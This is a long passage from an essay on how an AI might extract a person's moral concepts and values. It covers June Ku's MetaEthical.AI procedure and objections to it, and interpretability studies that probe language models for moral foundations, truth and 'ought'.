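To choose, the AI needs to know how these states relate to the rest of her mind. Suppose that when her brain is in b1 or b2, she believes her father is alone, that when it is in b3 or b4, she believes he has company, and that she wants him not to be alone. On the grouping {b1, b2} and {b3, b4}, she judges that she ought to go exactly when she believes he is alone. On the other grouping, her judgment is unrelated to what she believes or wants, so the criterion of rationality favours the first.

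That argument took her beliefs and wants as known, but the AI has to find those too. It could reverse all the labels at once, so that in b1 and b2 she believes her father has company, wants him to be alone, and visits to drive the company away. This reading makes her just as rational as the original one does. Ku's theory of content gives the AI some way to rule it out. Under this theory, the simplest mental contents are sense data, which refer to their own occurrence, and the mind builds all other contents by combining these logically and causally. If b1 regularly follows a phone call in which her father says that nobody has been round, reading b1 as a belief that he has company fits badly with her sense data.

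The criteria can also lead the AI to attribute desires a person doesn't have. Suppose the woman checks her phone every few minutes out of habit. An algorithm that gives her a desire to check it makes more of her behaviour rational and explains more of her brain, so this mistaken algorithm scores better on both rationality and ambition. It scores worse on compression only if the extra desire makes the description longer than treating the checking as a habit would. How the AI weighs these criteria against one another therefore affects which values it attributes to her.

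### Where "ought" sits

The woman's decision algorithm contains a first-order utility function, which ranks things such as visiting her father and staying in bed, and a higher-order one, which ranks decisions about what to value or how to decide. Ku locates "ought" in the standards behind the higher-order function. These standards, which Ku calls higher-order decision criteria, amount to the woman's higher-order preferences. The procedure doesn't involve finding a state that responds to the word "ought".

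Suppose she notices that her father has mattered less to her since the train fares went up. If she thinks ticket prices are no reason to care less about someone, she is applying a criterion of this kind. It concerns one of her values, not an action, and she may never have put it into words. On Ku's account, people's conscious desires and first-order moral views count for little unless they meet the standards those people implicitly appeal to when they reflect.

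Ku's theory describes how the AI should identify someone's higher-order utility function, but does not specify what standards that function contains. Ku suspects, though not as an official part of the theory, that in humans it amounts to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgments until they fit together. When one commenter asked whether utility consisted in happiness, money or the minimisation of prediction errors, the reply was mainly that the theory is neutral on this question.

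This fits part of the role description well, since a higher-order criterion can persist when she does not feel like going and can lead her to treat her reluctance as a mistake. But the description of the moral "ought" also included guilt, blame and advice to others, and Ku's criteria for choosing a decision algorithm don't refer to any of these. The AI therefore extracts something closer to the all-things-considered "ought". To find the moral one, a searcher would have to check which of her higher-order criteria lead to guilt when she violates them.

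EVR, the patient with frontal lobe damage, would be a hard case for the procedure. If Roskies is right, his moral judgments are intact but cut off from motivation. An extraction that favors instrumental rationality might attribute weaker standards to him, because they would make his choices look more sensible. To avoid mistaking this disconnection for the lack of a moral concept, it would have to give enough weight to his spoken answers and the brain states that produce them.

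### From standards to values

Once the AI has the decision algorithm, it computes what Ku calls the person's rational utility function. This is the utility function the algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions by its own higher-order standards, without unrelated distortions of value. Ku first tried to extract these standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think brains are too messy for that. In the final version, the AI simulates all the ways the person might continue from now on and combines the values these continuations end up with.

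Each continuation gets a weight that depends on its likelihood, on how optimal its decisions are by the person's higher-order standards, and on what Ku calls agential identity. Agential identity is low when something other than those standards has changed the person's values. Ku includes it to avoid uncovering the dispositions "of a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion".

An invented calculation for the woman shows the effect. It multiplies the three scores, which is one simple way to combine them.

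| Continuation | Optimality | Agential identity | Likelihood | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks over what her father means to her | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 | 68% |
| Her sister mocks the visits until she stops caring | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 25% |
| An illness leaves her indifferent to most people | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 6% |

She is more likely to give in to her sister than to think the matter through, but the reflective continuation counts for more than twice as much as the other two combined. If giving in scored 0.9 for both optimality and identity, it would dominate instead, so an error in extracting her standards would lead to an error in the values attributed to her.

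The AI combines the continuations with a social welfare function, a rule that economists use to turn many people's preferences into one ranking. It uses such a rule again to combine different people's rational utility functions, but first it has to translate each person's preferences into preferences about events in the world. The woman thinks of "my father" and the neighbour thinks of "the old man at number twelve", so the AI has to establish that they mean the same person before it can compare their preferences. Ku's outline compares the result to a centre of gravity between everyone's preferences.

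A commenter on the outline pointed out that the social welfare function in this step ranked outcomes but did not assign them numbers. An AI that knew only that the woman preferred a long visit to a short one, and a short one to none, could not tell whether she would prefer a guaranteed short visit or a 50% chance of a long visit and a 50% chance of none. Ku called this a "nice catch" and said that the rankings would probably have to cover lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) as well as single outcomes.

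The same commenter pointed out that the compromise depends on how finely the AI divides up the world. Merging two outcomes that everyone regards as the same changes the relative distances between preference orderings. For example, listing "visit by the nine o'clock train" and "visit by the ten o'clock train" separately puts "stay at home" one place further down a list. Ku replied that the initial version assumes that an oracle, or the AI's own model of the world, has already supplied the right divisions. This leaves the AI's designers with a choice that could favour some people over others.

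### The state of the code

Ku wrote the program in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, in order to write something close to mathematics and still have a compiler check it for bugs. The code is open source and includes long philosophical comments.

A reader of the first post expected some of its functions to require computations that nobody knows how to do, such as mapping each brain to its rational self's values. Ku asked for a specific function that was not computable, and named only one such problem in the code, its use of Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and no algorithm can calculate it in general. Ku thought that a finite approximation could replace it. The rest, according to Ku, should be computable in principle, although its complexity "may be super-duper exponentially exponential". The exchange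 was partly about what it means to know how to compute something, since the code can define a calculation exactly without showing how anyone could complete it in a practical amount of time.

Ku estimated that about 42% of the procedures had automated tests, which generally covered the easier procedures and simpler cases. Ku expected bugs in the rest, mostly minor ones. Code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one. The tests also check only whether the program does what Ku intended, so even if it passed them all, higher-order standards might be the wrong place to look for "ought". Ku described the work as a scaffold in which other people could replace one philosophical component with another. Ku later contributed to a framework for finding a model's concepts by their logical relations.

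### The thermostat

A commenter on the 2021 talk argued that desires depend on how a brain is connected to the world, using a simple thermostat as an example. The thermostat contains a metal spring that bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. Someone who examines only the thermostat can't tell whether its goal is to warm the room or to cool it, because that depends on whether the switch is wired to a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, if a new superintelligence first encountered a person with a wire stimulating the brain's pleasure centres, it might conclude that humans value pleasurable brain states. If it first encountered people in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies, even though the brains would be basically the same.

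Ku replied that the simplest systems with beliefs or desires refer only to their own sensory states. A more complex mind can refer to outside things, because we explain its reasoning better by attributing contents such as "the cause of this and that sensory state". The woman can think about her father as the cause of a certain voice on the phone and of many of her memories. A thermostat doesn't reason about causes, so it can't refer to outside things this way.

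Ku supports this with the idea of an intension, roughly a function from possible worlds to what a term refers to in each. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to the same animals, but they differ in meaning because they could have applied to different ones. On Ku's view, the intension is in the head, and the state of the world determines what the term refers to. An AI could then read the woman's intension from her brain model and use its model of the world to find her father.

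This is a good answer if intensions fix reference. Externalists about moral words will not accept it, since Ku's procedure uses only facts about the brain to determine what "right" refers to. The designers would have to either decide this dispute in Ku's favour or also give the AI records of the person's past and community.

### Better explanation for whom?

The commenter accepted much of what Ku said about reference, but the main worry was about Ku's claim that a certain mental content is the "better explanation" of a brain. The commenter asked for whom it is better. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle and predicts the future from the laws of physics, could predict which button a person will press without tracking any beliefs or desires. The commenter would want to tell such a demon to model people by their own standards for what counts as a belief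 or a desire.

Ku had already answered a related worry from a commenter, who proposed treating preferences as parts of our model of a human being rather than things we read off the brain, and having an AI infer them from all kinds of data about people. Ku agreed that a practical AI might use heuristics and such data, but insisted that it needs an accurate concept of what these approximate. Ku also rejected the view that only microphysical states exist, arguing that a physical state that plays the right role is a real belief or desire.

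That reply explains how beliefs can be real, but it doesn't settle which description of a brain is best. The compression criterion helps, because a short description of a long table is short whoever reads it. But a short description usually loses some accuracy, and a demon that predicts everything perfectly has no reason to accept any loss. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity. The commenter's suggestion of using the woman's own standards is attractive, but the AI cannot learn them until it has interpreted her. It could start with a tradeoff the designers chose, then check whether the woman, as it interprets her, would endorse that tradeoff.

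### Distortion and value

Another commenter, writing on the outline, doubted that Ku could separate a person's values from distortions of them, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". On this view, much of what makes people unique is how they depart from some universal norm, so removing the distortions might make everyone alike.

Ku defines a distortion as any change in value that does not come from satisfying one's higher-order decision criteria. Ku expects noise, biases and mere associations to qualify, but they are not part of the definition. A higher-order criterion that is overridden by another resembles an outweighed reason and is not a distortion. Ku also doubts that any norms are universal to all agents, but expects large overlaps among humans because of their shared evolution, with subtle differences due to development and environment. Even people who share a norm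 can remain different if the norm takes their present state into account.

The definition protects tastes more than the commenter feared, because it applies to changes. If the woman already loves the seaside town where her father lives, only because she spent her childhood summers there, every continuation starts with that love. It disappears from the result only if her own standards reject it or something else removes it in the heavily weighted continuations. Extraction is the harder problem, because the AI relies on the decision algorithm it has attributed to her to classify her loyalty to her family as a standard or an association, and she might classify it differently.

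### Relying on one theory

A commenter on the 2021 talk preferred Paul Christiano's 2012 formalisation of indirect normativity, a proposal to define an AI's goal by what simulated people would decide after extended reflection. The commenter was not convinced by Ku's metaethical assumptions, and Christiano's proposal seemed to require fewer. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* gives a general reason for such caution. It describes metaethics as unsolved, with every proposed solution resting on flawed or inconclusive arguments, so the correct position for now is confusion or uncertainty.

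The same commenter suspected that people's moral views depend heavily on status games, in which they compete for standing in a group, and asked what the algorithm would do with people whose games make them want to keep further reflection from changing their views. Ku answered that status games are another source of bias, which the procedure avoids by following correct reasoning. Ku thought they were a bigger problem for Christiano, whose approach simulates the entire person, including the biases. The simulated people might get wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots, go subtly insane in their strange circumstances, or gradually turn into different people.

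Ku's own procedure, however, also simulates whole continuations of a person, because brains are messy. It differs from Christiano's in its weighting, which is only as good as the standards the AI has extracted. Suppose a man's group has taught him that a decent person never reconsiders the group's beliefs. If he applies this rule when deciding what to value, it counts as one of his higher-order criteria, and Ku's definition doesn't treat it as a distortion. His other standards might overrule it, for example if he also thinks that people should give up beliefs they hold only out of fear. Otherwise the AI would keep his views fixed, as his group wanted.

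Ku was sympathetic to the concern that an AI built on one theory may be brittle, and suggested several safeguards. The AI's designers could use metasemantics to check whether our concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program. They could also require the AI to show its work, and evaluate its solutions to unrelated philosophical problems. Ideally, the program would correct its own theory, as long as it started with an adequate one. The first safeguard is weaker if the check uses Ku's theory of meaning, because a mistake in that theory could affect both the program and the check. Unrelated philosophical problems would provide a more independent test.

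### From what "right" refers to, to what is right

Ku writes in the first post that the AI arrives at what we should do by working out the implications of the standards it finds. This moves from a theory of what moral thoughts are about to conclusions about what is right. Hambly and Yeo argue in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology* that steps of this kind cannot justify their conclusions.

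Hambly and Yeo begin with Richard Boyd's theory, a causal theory of the kind that Horgan and Timmons attacked. Suppose that the property regulating our use of "right" is maximising the satisfaction of people's desires. Then "x is right" attributes that property to x, so the sentence is true if and only if x has it. It follows that an act is right if and only if it maximises the satisfaction of desires. This seems to prove a form of utilitarianism from the way a word works. Hambly and Yeo don't deny that the conclusion follows from the premises, but they argue, for three reasons, that accepting the premises doesn't give someone a new justification for the conclusion.

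One disposition people have is not to accept that a property makes a moral difference until they have checked its moral relevance. They check by looking at particular cases, judging the property directly, or seeking reflective equilibrium. A good theory of what "right" refers to should respect this disposition, but the argument from Boyd's theory omits the check. The considerations that support the theory therefore also count against using it in this way.

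A further reason is that philosophers usually support such a theory by showing that it gives the correct verdict in familiar cases, such as that donating to charity is right. This assumes that some of our moral judgments are true, so an argument from the theory back to moral conclusions cannot establish that they are. Hambly and Yeo compare this to a zoo visitor who sees animals that look like zebras, concludes that they are zebras, and infers that they are not mules painted with stripes. The animals' appearance cannot justify that last claim, because the visitor had to assume it in order to trust their appearance.

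Even if someone solved these problems, the argument would be unnecessary, because the moral judgments that support the theory also support the moral conclusion directly, and would do so even if the theory were false. Similarly, if Jones kicks a ball between two white posts, an observer has reason to think a football match is in progress, whether or not the referee allows the goal.

Hambly and Yeo apply these points to Jackson and Pettit's moral functionalism, which is closer to Ku's approach because it identifies rightness by its role in people's thinking. If the theory uses people's current moral views, it has all three problems. If it uses the views they would reach after debate and critical reflection, it may avoid the first two, since reflection can include the missing check, but the detour remains. Ku's scheme resembles this second version. When the simulated woman thinks over what her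 father means to her, she may ask directly whether his loneliness matters, which would be the required kind of check. An AI that only calculated what fits her standards, without simulating anyone asking such a question, would skip that check.

Hambly and Yeo also consider someone who learns from an oracle that a certain theory of moral reference is true. They grant that this person could rely on the theory without checking whether the property it picks out is morally relevant, but only because the oracle must have checked already. An AI's designers are in a worse position, because they are relying on their own theory, and nobody has checked all the conclusions an AI might draw from it.

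The argument does not show that Ku's theory is false or that an AI using it would act wrongly. If the theory were true and the AI applied it correctly, the AI's conclusions would also be true. But the designers could not defend a surprising conclusion just by citing the theory. If the AI concluded that the woman ought to stop visiting her father altogether, they would have to examine its reasons as they would any other moral argument.

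One might object that we cannot know which moral judgments to trust in such an examination until we know what they are about. Similarly, we cannot tell whether a darts player's overhand throw is reliable without knowing which target the player is aiming at. Hambly and Yeo reply that if two targets overlap and most overhand throws land in the overlap, the throw is reliable whichever target the player intends. Most theories of moral reference probably agree that it is right to benefit someone when doing so requires no sacrifice. The designers could start with such cases, and trust the AI's harder conclusions more if the same methods of reasoning got the easy cases right.

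## Finding candidate representations

Nobody can yet run Ku's procedure on a brain, so researchers need another way to narrow internal activity down to a short list of candidates. They have developed two methods, and much of the evidence about how well these find moral concepts comes from language models. One method is to collect examples that people have labelled, such as sentences about cruelty and sentences about gardening, and look for whatever in the network's activity separates them. This requires someone who already knows the right labels. The other is to write down the relations that a concept must satisfy and look for whatever in the network satisfies them, which requires someone who knows how the concept works.

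### Starting from labelled examples

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, took labels from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral judgment draws on a few innate concerns, or "foundations". The study used six of them: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, and each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The study trained a linear probe to separate moral from neutral sentences on 32 of the pairs and tested it on the other eight. A linear probe's weights form a direction, so the method gave one candidate direction per foundation at each of the 16 layers, or processing stages, of OLMo-2 1B, a small language model.

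All six probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but a perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of only 79%. Each probe also had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, so many different directions could have separated those sentences. Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes 200 times on resampled pairs and found that the directions stayed much the same in the last ten layers but were less stable in the first six.

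The angles between the directions are more informative. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. A model that represented only whether a text is about morality would give six nearly identical directions. Reblitz-Richardson found a mean cosine of about 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Six probes for non-moral properties such as tense, sentiment and topic, built in the same way, had a mean cosine of 0.013. The moral directions are therefore distinct but have something in common. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether that common part is moral or emotional, since moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged. A poor choice of neutral sentences can also create a common part unrelated to the concepts. When the six non-moral properties were all contrasted with one shared pool of neutral statements, their mean cosine rose to 0.53.

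Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people together, form another. There are only ten ways to divide six things into two groups of three, so the smallest p-value this test could produce was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The values in the small model ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, which is no evidence for the predicted grouping but doesn't rule out a small effect.

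Reblitz-Richardson also took a larger model from the same family and sorted its activity for moral sentences into clusters without using labels. The best agreement between the clusters and the foundations was 0.032, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The probes could easily detect the foundations in the model's activity, but other differences in that activity were much more prominent.

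In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with a better control. They studied 14 models from four families and covered five foundations, leaving out liberty. They used a language model to expand a published set of short moral scenarios to about 200 per category, and human reviewers checked the scenarios. For comparison, they used breaches of social convention, following Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules. To get a direction for care, for example, they averaged the model's activity over the care scenarios and subtracted the average for the conventional ones. This removes much of what the two kinds of scenario share, such as the fact that somebody is breaking a rule.

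They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of a base model (one without further training as an assistant) and a foundation, posts labelled with the foundation scored higher along its direction than the social-norm posts did. The gaps were modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. In the median base model, a random moral post scores higher than a random social-norm post about 61% of the time for authority and 56% for loyalty, where chance is 50%. Yu and colleagues also reported each result at the layer where the separation was largest, which inflates the numbers. Still, the directions came from short invented scenarios and also worked on real online posts, so they cannot depend entirely on the style of the scenarios.

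Yu and colleagues next looked for sparse autoencoder features that pointed the same way as their directions. In one model, some of the features for care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Other features look more like topics than moral concerns. Some of those nearest the authority direction responded to the founding of institutions, and two of those nearest the sanctity direction responded to the religious education of Christian children.

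Finally, they steered the models by adding or subtracting each direction. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the direction raised the model's scores on the matching part of a moral questionnaire and subtracting it lowered them, roughly in proportion to the amount. This is some evidence that the directions affect the models' output about morality, which accuracy alone could not show.

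The predicted grouping did not appear here either. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12. In Reblitz-Richardson's small model, the most consistent pairing was sanctity and care. The two studies used different models, contrasts and measures of distance, and any of these could explain the disagreement. A searcher should not read much into how candidates are arranged until the same arrangement appears with a different contrast.

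### What a successful probe leaves open

Both studies labelled texts by the kind of moral concern they raise. The care foundation covers both kindness and cruelty, so a text can belong to it whatever the verdict on the act. "I ought to visit my father, who is lonely" and "My father is lonely, but I needn't visit him" both concern care. A direction that stands for care would respond to both, so it would give an AI no reason to prefer visiting over not visiting. To find a candidate for "ought", the searcher needs texts labelled by verdict, including cases where the same visit is required in one situation (the daughter promised to go) and optional in another (her brother is already there).

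Even with such labels, a probe may detect only moral words, so separate controls are needed. It may also detect information that the model never uses, so some researchers train probes on a model's own choices instead.

The labels limit what a probe can find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers can probe only for concepts they have already defined precisely enough to build good data. If an AI's designers labelled the cases used to search the woman's mind, the probe would learn to find whatever in her mind best matches their ethics. She could label the cases herself, but then the probe would be fitted to what she says. If she says she ought to visit her father every week just because a good daughter would say that, the probe will be trained on that claim.

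Labels do have the practical advantage of letting a searcher pick out a distinction that is faint in the activity, as the foundations were in Reblitz-Richardson's models, and check the result on new cases.

### Searching for a concept by its relations

In 2023 Hänni, writing for a research team that included June Ku, described a way to search without labels. The searcher lists the relations that a set of concepts should satisfy, turns them into a loss (a number that measures how badly a candidate violates the relations), and looks for features of the network that make the loss small. Hänni gives the example of a model that we think assigns utilities to outcomes. We could not train a probe on labels if we had no idea what the utilities were, but we might know what relations any assignment of utilities must satisfy. Hänni notes that the approach closely resembles the part of Ku's MetaEthical.AI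 that matches an algorithm to a brain, except that it applies to artificial networks.

The method behind this is named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and Lewis's way of defining terms by their roles is a version of it. Hänni illustrates it with a toy theory in which electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. Someone who has never heard of "electron" or "charge" can replace them with X and Y, and look for a kind of thing X and a property Y that make all three claims true. If nothing fits perfectly, the best choice is the one that makes the claims false least often. Hänni points out that it is unclear which meanings we may choose from, and that some convoluted meaning will probably fit the claims well without being anything we had in mind. Searching inside a trained network may help with both problems. The network's features form a definite set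 of options, and the network learned them because they were useful.

In this framework, a labelled example is one more relation that a candidate must satisfy, so the two methods differ only in degree. Hänni suggests that a concept must be natural for the network if a few relations are enough to identify it, but may not be if finding it takes hundreds of labels. Hänni's post proposed new experiments, but the team had not run any of them when it appeared. The evidence for the approach came from earlier work on truth.

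### Truth as the first case

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for a direction that represents whether a statement is true. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". From the activity for each version they subtracted the average for all versions with that answer, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves would not dominate. A linear probe then gave each version a score between 0 and 1. If p is the score for "Yes" and q the score for "No", the loss for the pair is

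(p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)².

The first term penalises inconsistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. The second penalises a lack of confidence. Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2. If the scores were consistent, "Yes" would get 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The second term is the square of the smaller score, 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05.

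| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why the loss needs the confidence term, since a probe that output 0.5 for everything would be perfectly consistent. The last two rows show that the loss does not determine which end of the direction is "true", because a probe that got every answer backwards would score as well as one that got them all right. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate, which requires a little outside knowledge.

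Burns and colleagues tried the method on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the questions, the method's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The result most relevant to a search for "ought" came from placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the method's accuracy. The method can therefore sometimes find something that stays the same while the model's statements change, much as a person's judgment can stay the same while she says what her family wants to hear.

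### Why consistency isn't enough

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can perfectly satisfy Burns and colleagues' conditions. Burns and colleagues had thought that few features other than truth would do so. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a score of 1 and "No" a score of 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when it has an odd number. The scores always add up to one and are always confident, so the loss is zero. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that it could be linear or that training would find it.

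Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In one, they asked a model whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The method's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to tell the two words apart perfectly. In another, they inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. They concede that these probes may only have checked whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. In a third, earlier examples in the prompt showed that Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes then predicted the wrong answers she would give on new texts about companies, although she had not said anything about those texts.

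They also compared the method with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activity varies most and ignores consistency. The two agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would have. This suggests the method finds whatever is prominent in the contrast between the two versions, which is often truth but can be something else.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, traced this to the loss. They removed one term at a time on five sets of statements where the method works well. Average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% without the consistency term, but fell to between 60% and 70% without the confidence term. A direction along which the activity hardly varies gives every statement a score near 0.5, so it looks consistent without meaning anything. The confidence term steers the search towards directions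 with a lot of variation. They propose looking instead for a direction in which the two versions of a statement cancel out relative to how much the activity varies along it. They could solve this problem exactly, which removed the dependence on a random starting point and gave similar accuracy. But this does not answer Farquhar's objection, because, as they point out, any binary variable should show the same consistency.

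Burns and colleagues removed the most prominent difference in the activity, between "Yes" and "No", and assumed that the next most prominent was knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to improve on this by sorting the activity into clusters first and subtracting each cluster's average, which also removes distractions such as "Banana". This helps with distractions that divide the data into clusters, but it doesn't guarantee that what remains is the concept.

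Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a stronger condition. Their method looks for a set of true/false labels that has no obvious contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true, and where the model can predict each label from the others. For mathematical solutions and common misconceptions, training a model on these labels worked as well as training it on the correct ones. For judgments of which reply was more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels. A searcher could use such labels to train a probe.

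But Wen and colleagues also built a task they expected their method to fail. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected the quality of a poem with the sun. The method would have the same trouble finding a woman's unusual idea of duty in a general language model. It might succeed in a model of her own mind, where that idea would presumably be prominent.

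### From truth to "ought"

Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, but an act and its omission may both be permissible. For example, the woman may judge that she is free to bring the neighbour flowers or not. Her scores for "I ought to do it" (a) and "I ought not to do it" (b) should then both be low, but Burns's consistency term would wrongly penalise them. If both scores were 0.1, the penalty would be (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64.

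The rule should forbid an act from being both required and prohibited, and nothing else. A suitable penalty is zero when a + b is at most one, and (a + b − 1)² otherwise. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 still give a penalty of 0.01, scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.49, and scores of 0.1 and 0.1 give zero. Philosophers who believe in real moral dilemmas would reject even this rule for moral duties, since they think someone can be obliged to do two incompatible things. The rule is safer for the all-things-considered "ought", which has to settle what she should do.

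The weaker rule accepts a useless probe that gives every act zero on both scores and so treats everything as permissible. Burns's confidence term doesn't rule this probe out, because it penalises only the smaller of the two scores, which is already zero. The searcher could require one of the two scores to be close to one, but that would make every act, including the flowers, either a duty or a wrong. A better remedy is to require that the scores vary across acts, or to add a few labelled cases in which the woman plainly thinks she ought to do something.

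Neither remedy excludes candidates that represent some other kind of requirement. The table below gives invented scores for doing and omitting each of three acts.

| Act | Moral "ought" | Legal duty | Etiquette | Belief about what she will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting her father | 0.9, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Filing her tax return | 0.7, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Thanking her hosts | 0.3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 |

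No pair adds up to more than one, so all four columns have a penalty of zero. The last column is about whether she will do something, not about a requirement. It passes because the scores for any consistent belief of that kind add up to exactly one.

Adding more logical constraints does not help much to isolate moral concepts. The role description for "ought" included the inference from an act to the steps it needs. If the only train leaves at nine, catching it should score at least as high as the visit, and the searcher can add a penalty for any shortfall. But a legal duty to appear in court also extends to whatever she must do to get there, and etiquette works in much the same way. Confidence fits the constraint too, since she cannot consistently be more confident that she will visit than that she will catch the only train. The inference to other people in the same situation doesn't isolate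 morality either, because laws and manners are usually general too.

The searcher therefore has to add relations that go beyond logic. One is independence from authority, which Turiel's test looks for and which legal duties and rules of etiquette lack. Another is independence from prediction, since the woman can be certain that she will stay at home and still judge that she ought to go. With Hänni's framework, the searcher could look for "ought", guilt and intention together and require the expected connections between them. These relations have exceptions, and people dispute some of them, so a candidate that violates one should receive a penalty that other evidence can outweigh.

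Even then, the woman's representations of other people's moral judgments would remain as rival candidates. Farquhar and colleagues predict that adding further consistency conditions will still leave features that represent what other people believe, because a good predictor of text needs to track the beliefs of many groups and individuals. The woman's mind contains a model of her sister, who has her own concept of "ought". What the woman believes her sister thinks about the visit will follow the same logic as her own judgment, and it may also stay the same if the law changes. It differs from her own judgment mainly in how it is connected to her guilt and intentions, and that difference holds only if she does not care too much what her sister thinks.

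### Looking for "good"

A search for "good" could begin with how people weigh uncertain outcomes. If a feature represents how good an outcome is, its value for a gamble should be the average of its values for the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a long visit scores 10 and no visit scores 0, an even chance of each should score 5.

Hänni warns that the expectation of any random variable satisfies this condition. If the long visit costs £30 in train fares and staying at home costs nothing, the expected fare for the same gamble is their weighted average, £15. Features that tracked expected spending or expected hours away from home would therefore pass the test as well as one that tracked goodness. An AI that mistook the spending feature for "good" would send her on the most expensive journey available. Hänni suggests putting the model in situations that make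 utility very prominent in its activity, or training it further to the same end. With a person, the nearest equivalent would be to record her brain while she makes choices that matter to her, but this would help only if goodness then stood out more than cost.

### Combining the methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods of both kinds under harder conditions than usual. They trained the labelled methods on easy cases, such as which of two numbers is larger, and then applied them to harder ones. No method did reliably well, and each of the difficulties they tested would also arise in a search for "ought".

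One difficulty was a distracting property that stood out more than the intended one. In a collection of politicians' statements, most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt was about factual accuracy. A search for duty might similarly find approval or emotional warmth. Another difficulty was a lopsided set of examples, with mostly safe computer commands and few malicious ones. A realistic list of acts would be at least as lopsided, because most of the things a person could do on a Sunday are neither required nor forbidden. The last difficulty was questions without a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political value claims, and wanted confident scores for the mathematics and middling ones for the politics, but the methods often gave confident scores for both. A probe for "ought" that always gives confident scores would misrepresent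 a woman who is torn about whether to go.

They also tried combining easy labelled cases with a search for structure, and pooling several predictors in the hope that at least one had found the right property. Both helped somewhat, but neither was dependable. This was disappointing for finding truth, because the aim was a single method that gives the right answer. Someone looking for "ought" can instead keep the pooled predictors separate and test each as a candidate.

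## Checking that a candidate does not merely detect moral words

A state can become a candidate just because moral cases tend to contain moral words. Searches for other concepts have the same problem. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, points out that researchers who reported "emotion circuits" in language models had used texts that named the emotion, so the circuits might detect only words such as "devastated".

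In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) built a test for moral judgment and ran it on 14 language models. They start from prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may continue with "justified" or "wrong". If a component of the model changes this answer, it may be responding to moral content, such as the theft and the child's illness. It may help to judge conduct by any norm, including manners and prudence. Or it may be responding to the cue word "morally", which signals a moral question without settling the answer.

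These three readings make different predictions. A component that responds to moral content should matter more for a theft than for a rude remark, whether or not the prompt contains "morally". A component that responds to all norms should matter equally for both. A component that detects the cue word should stop mattering when the word is removed from the prompt.

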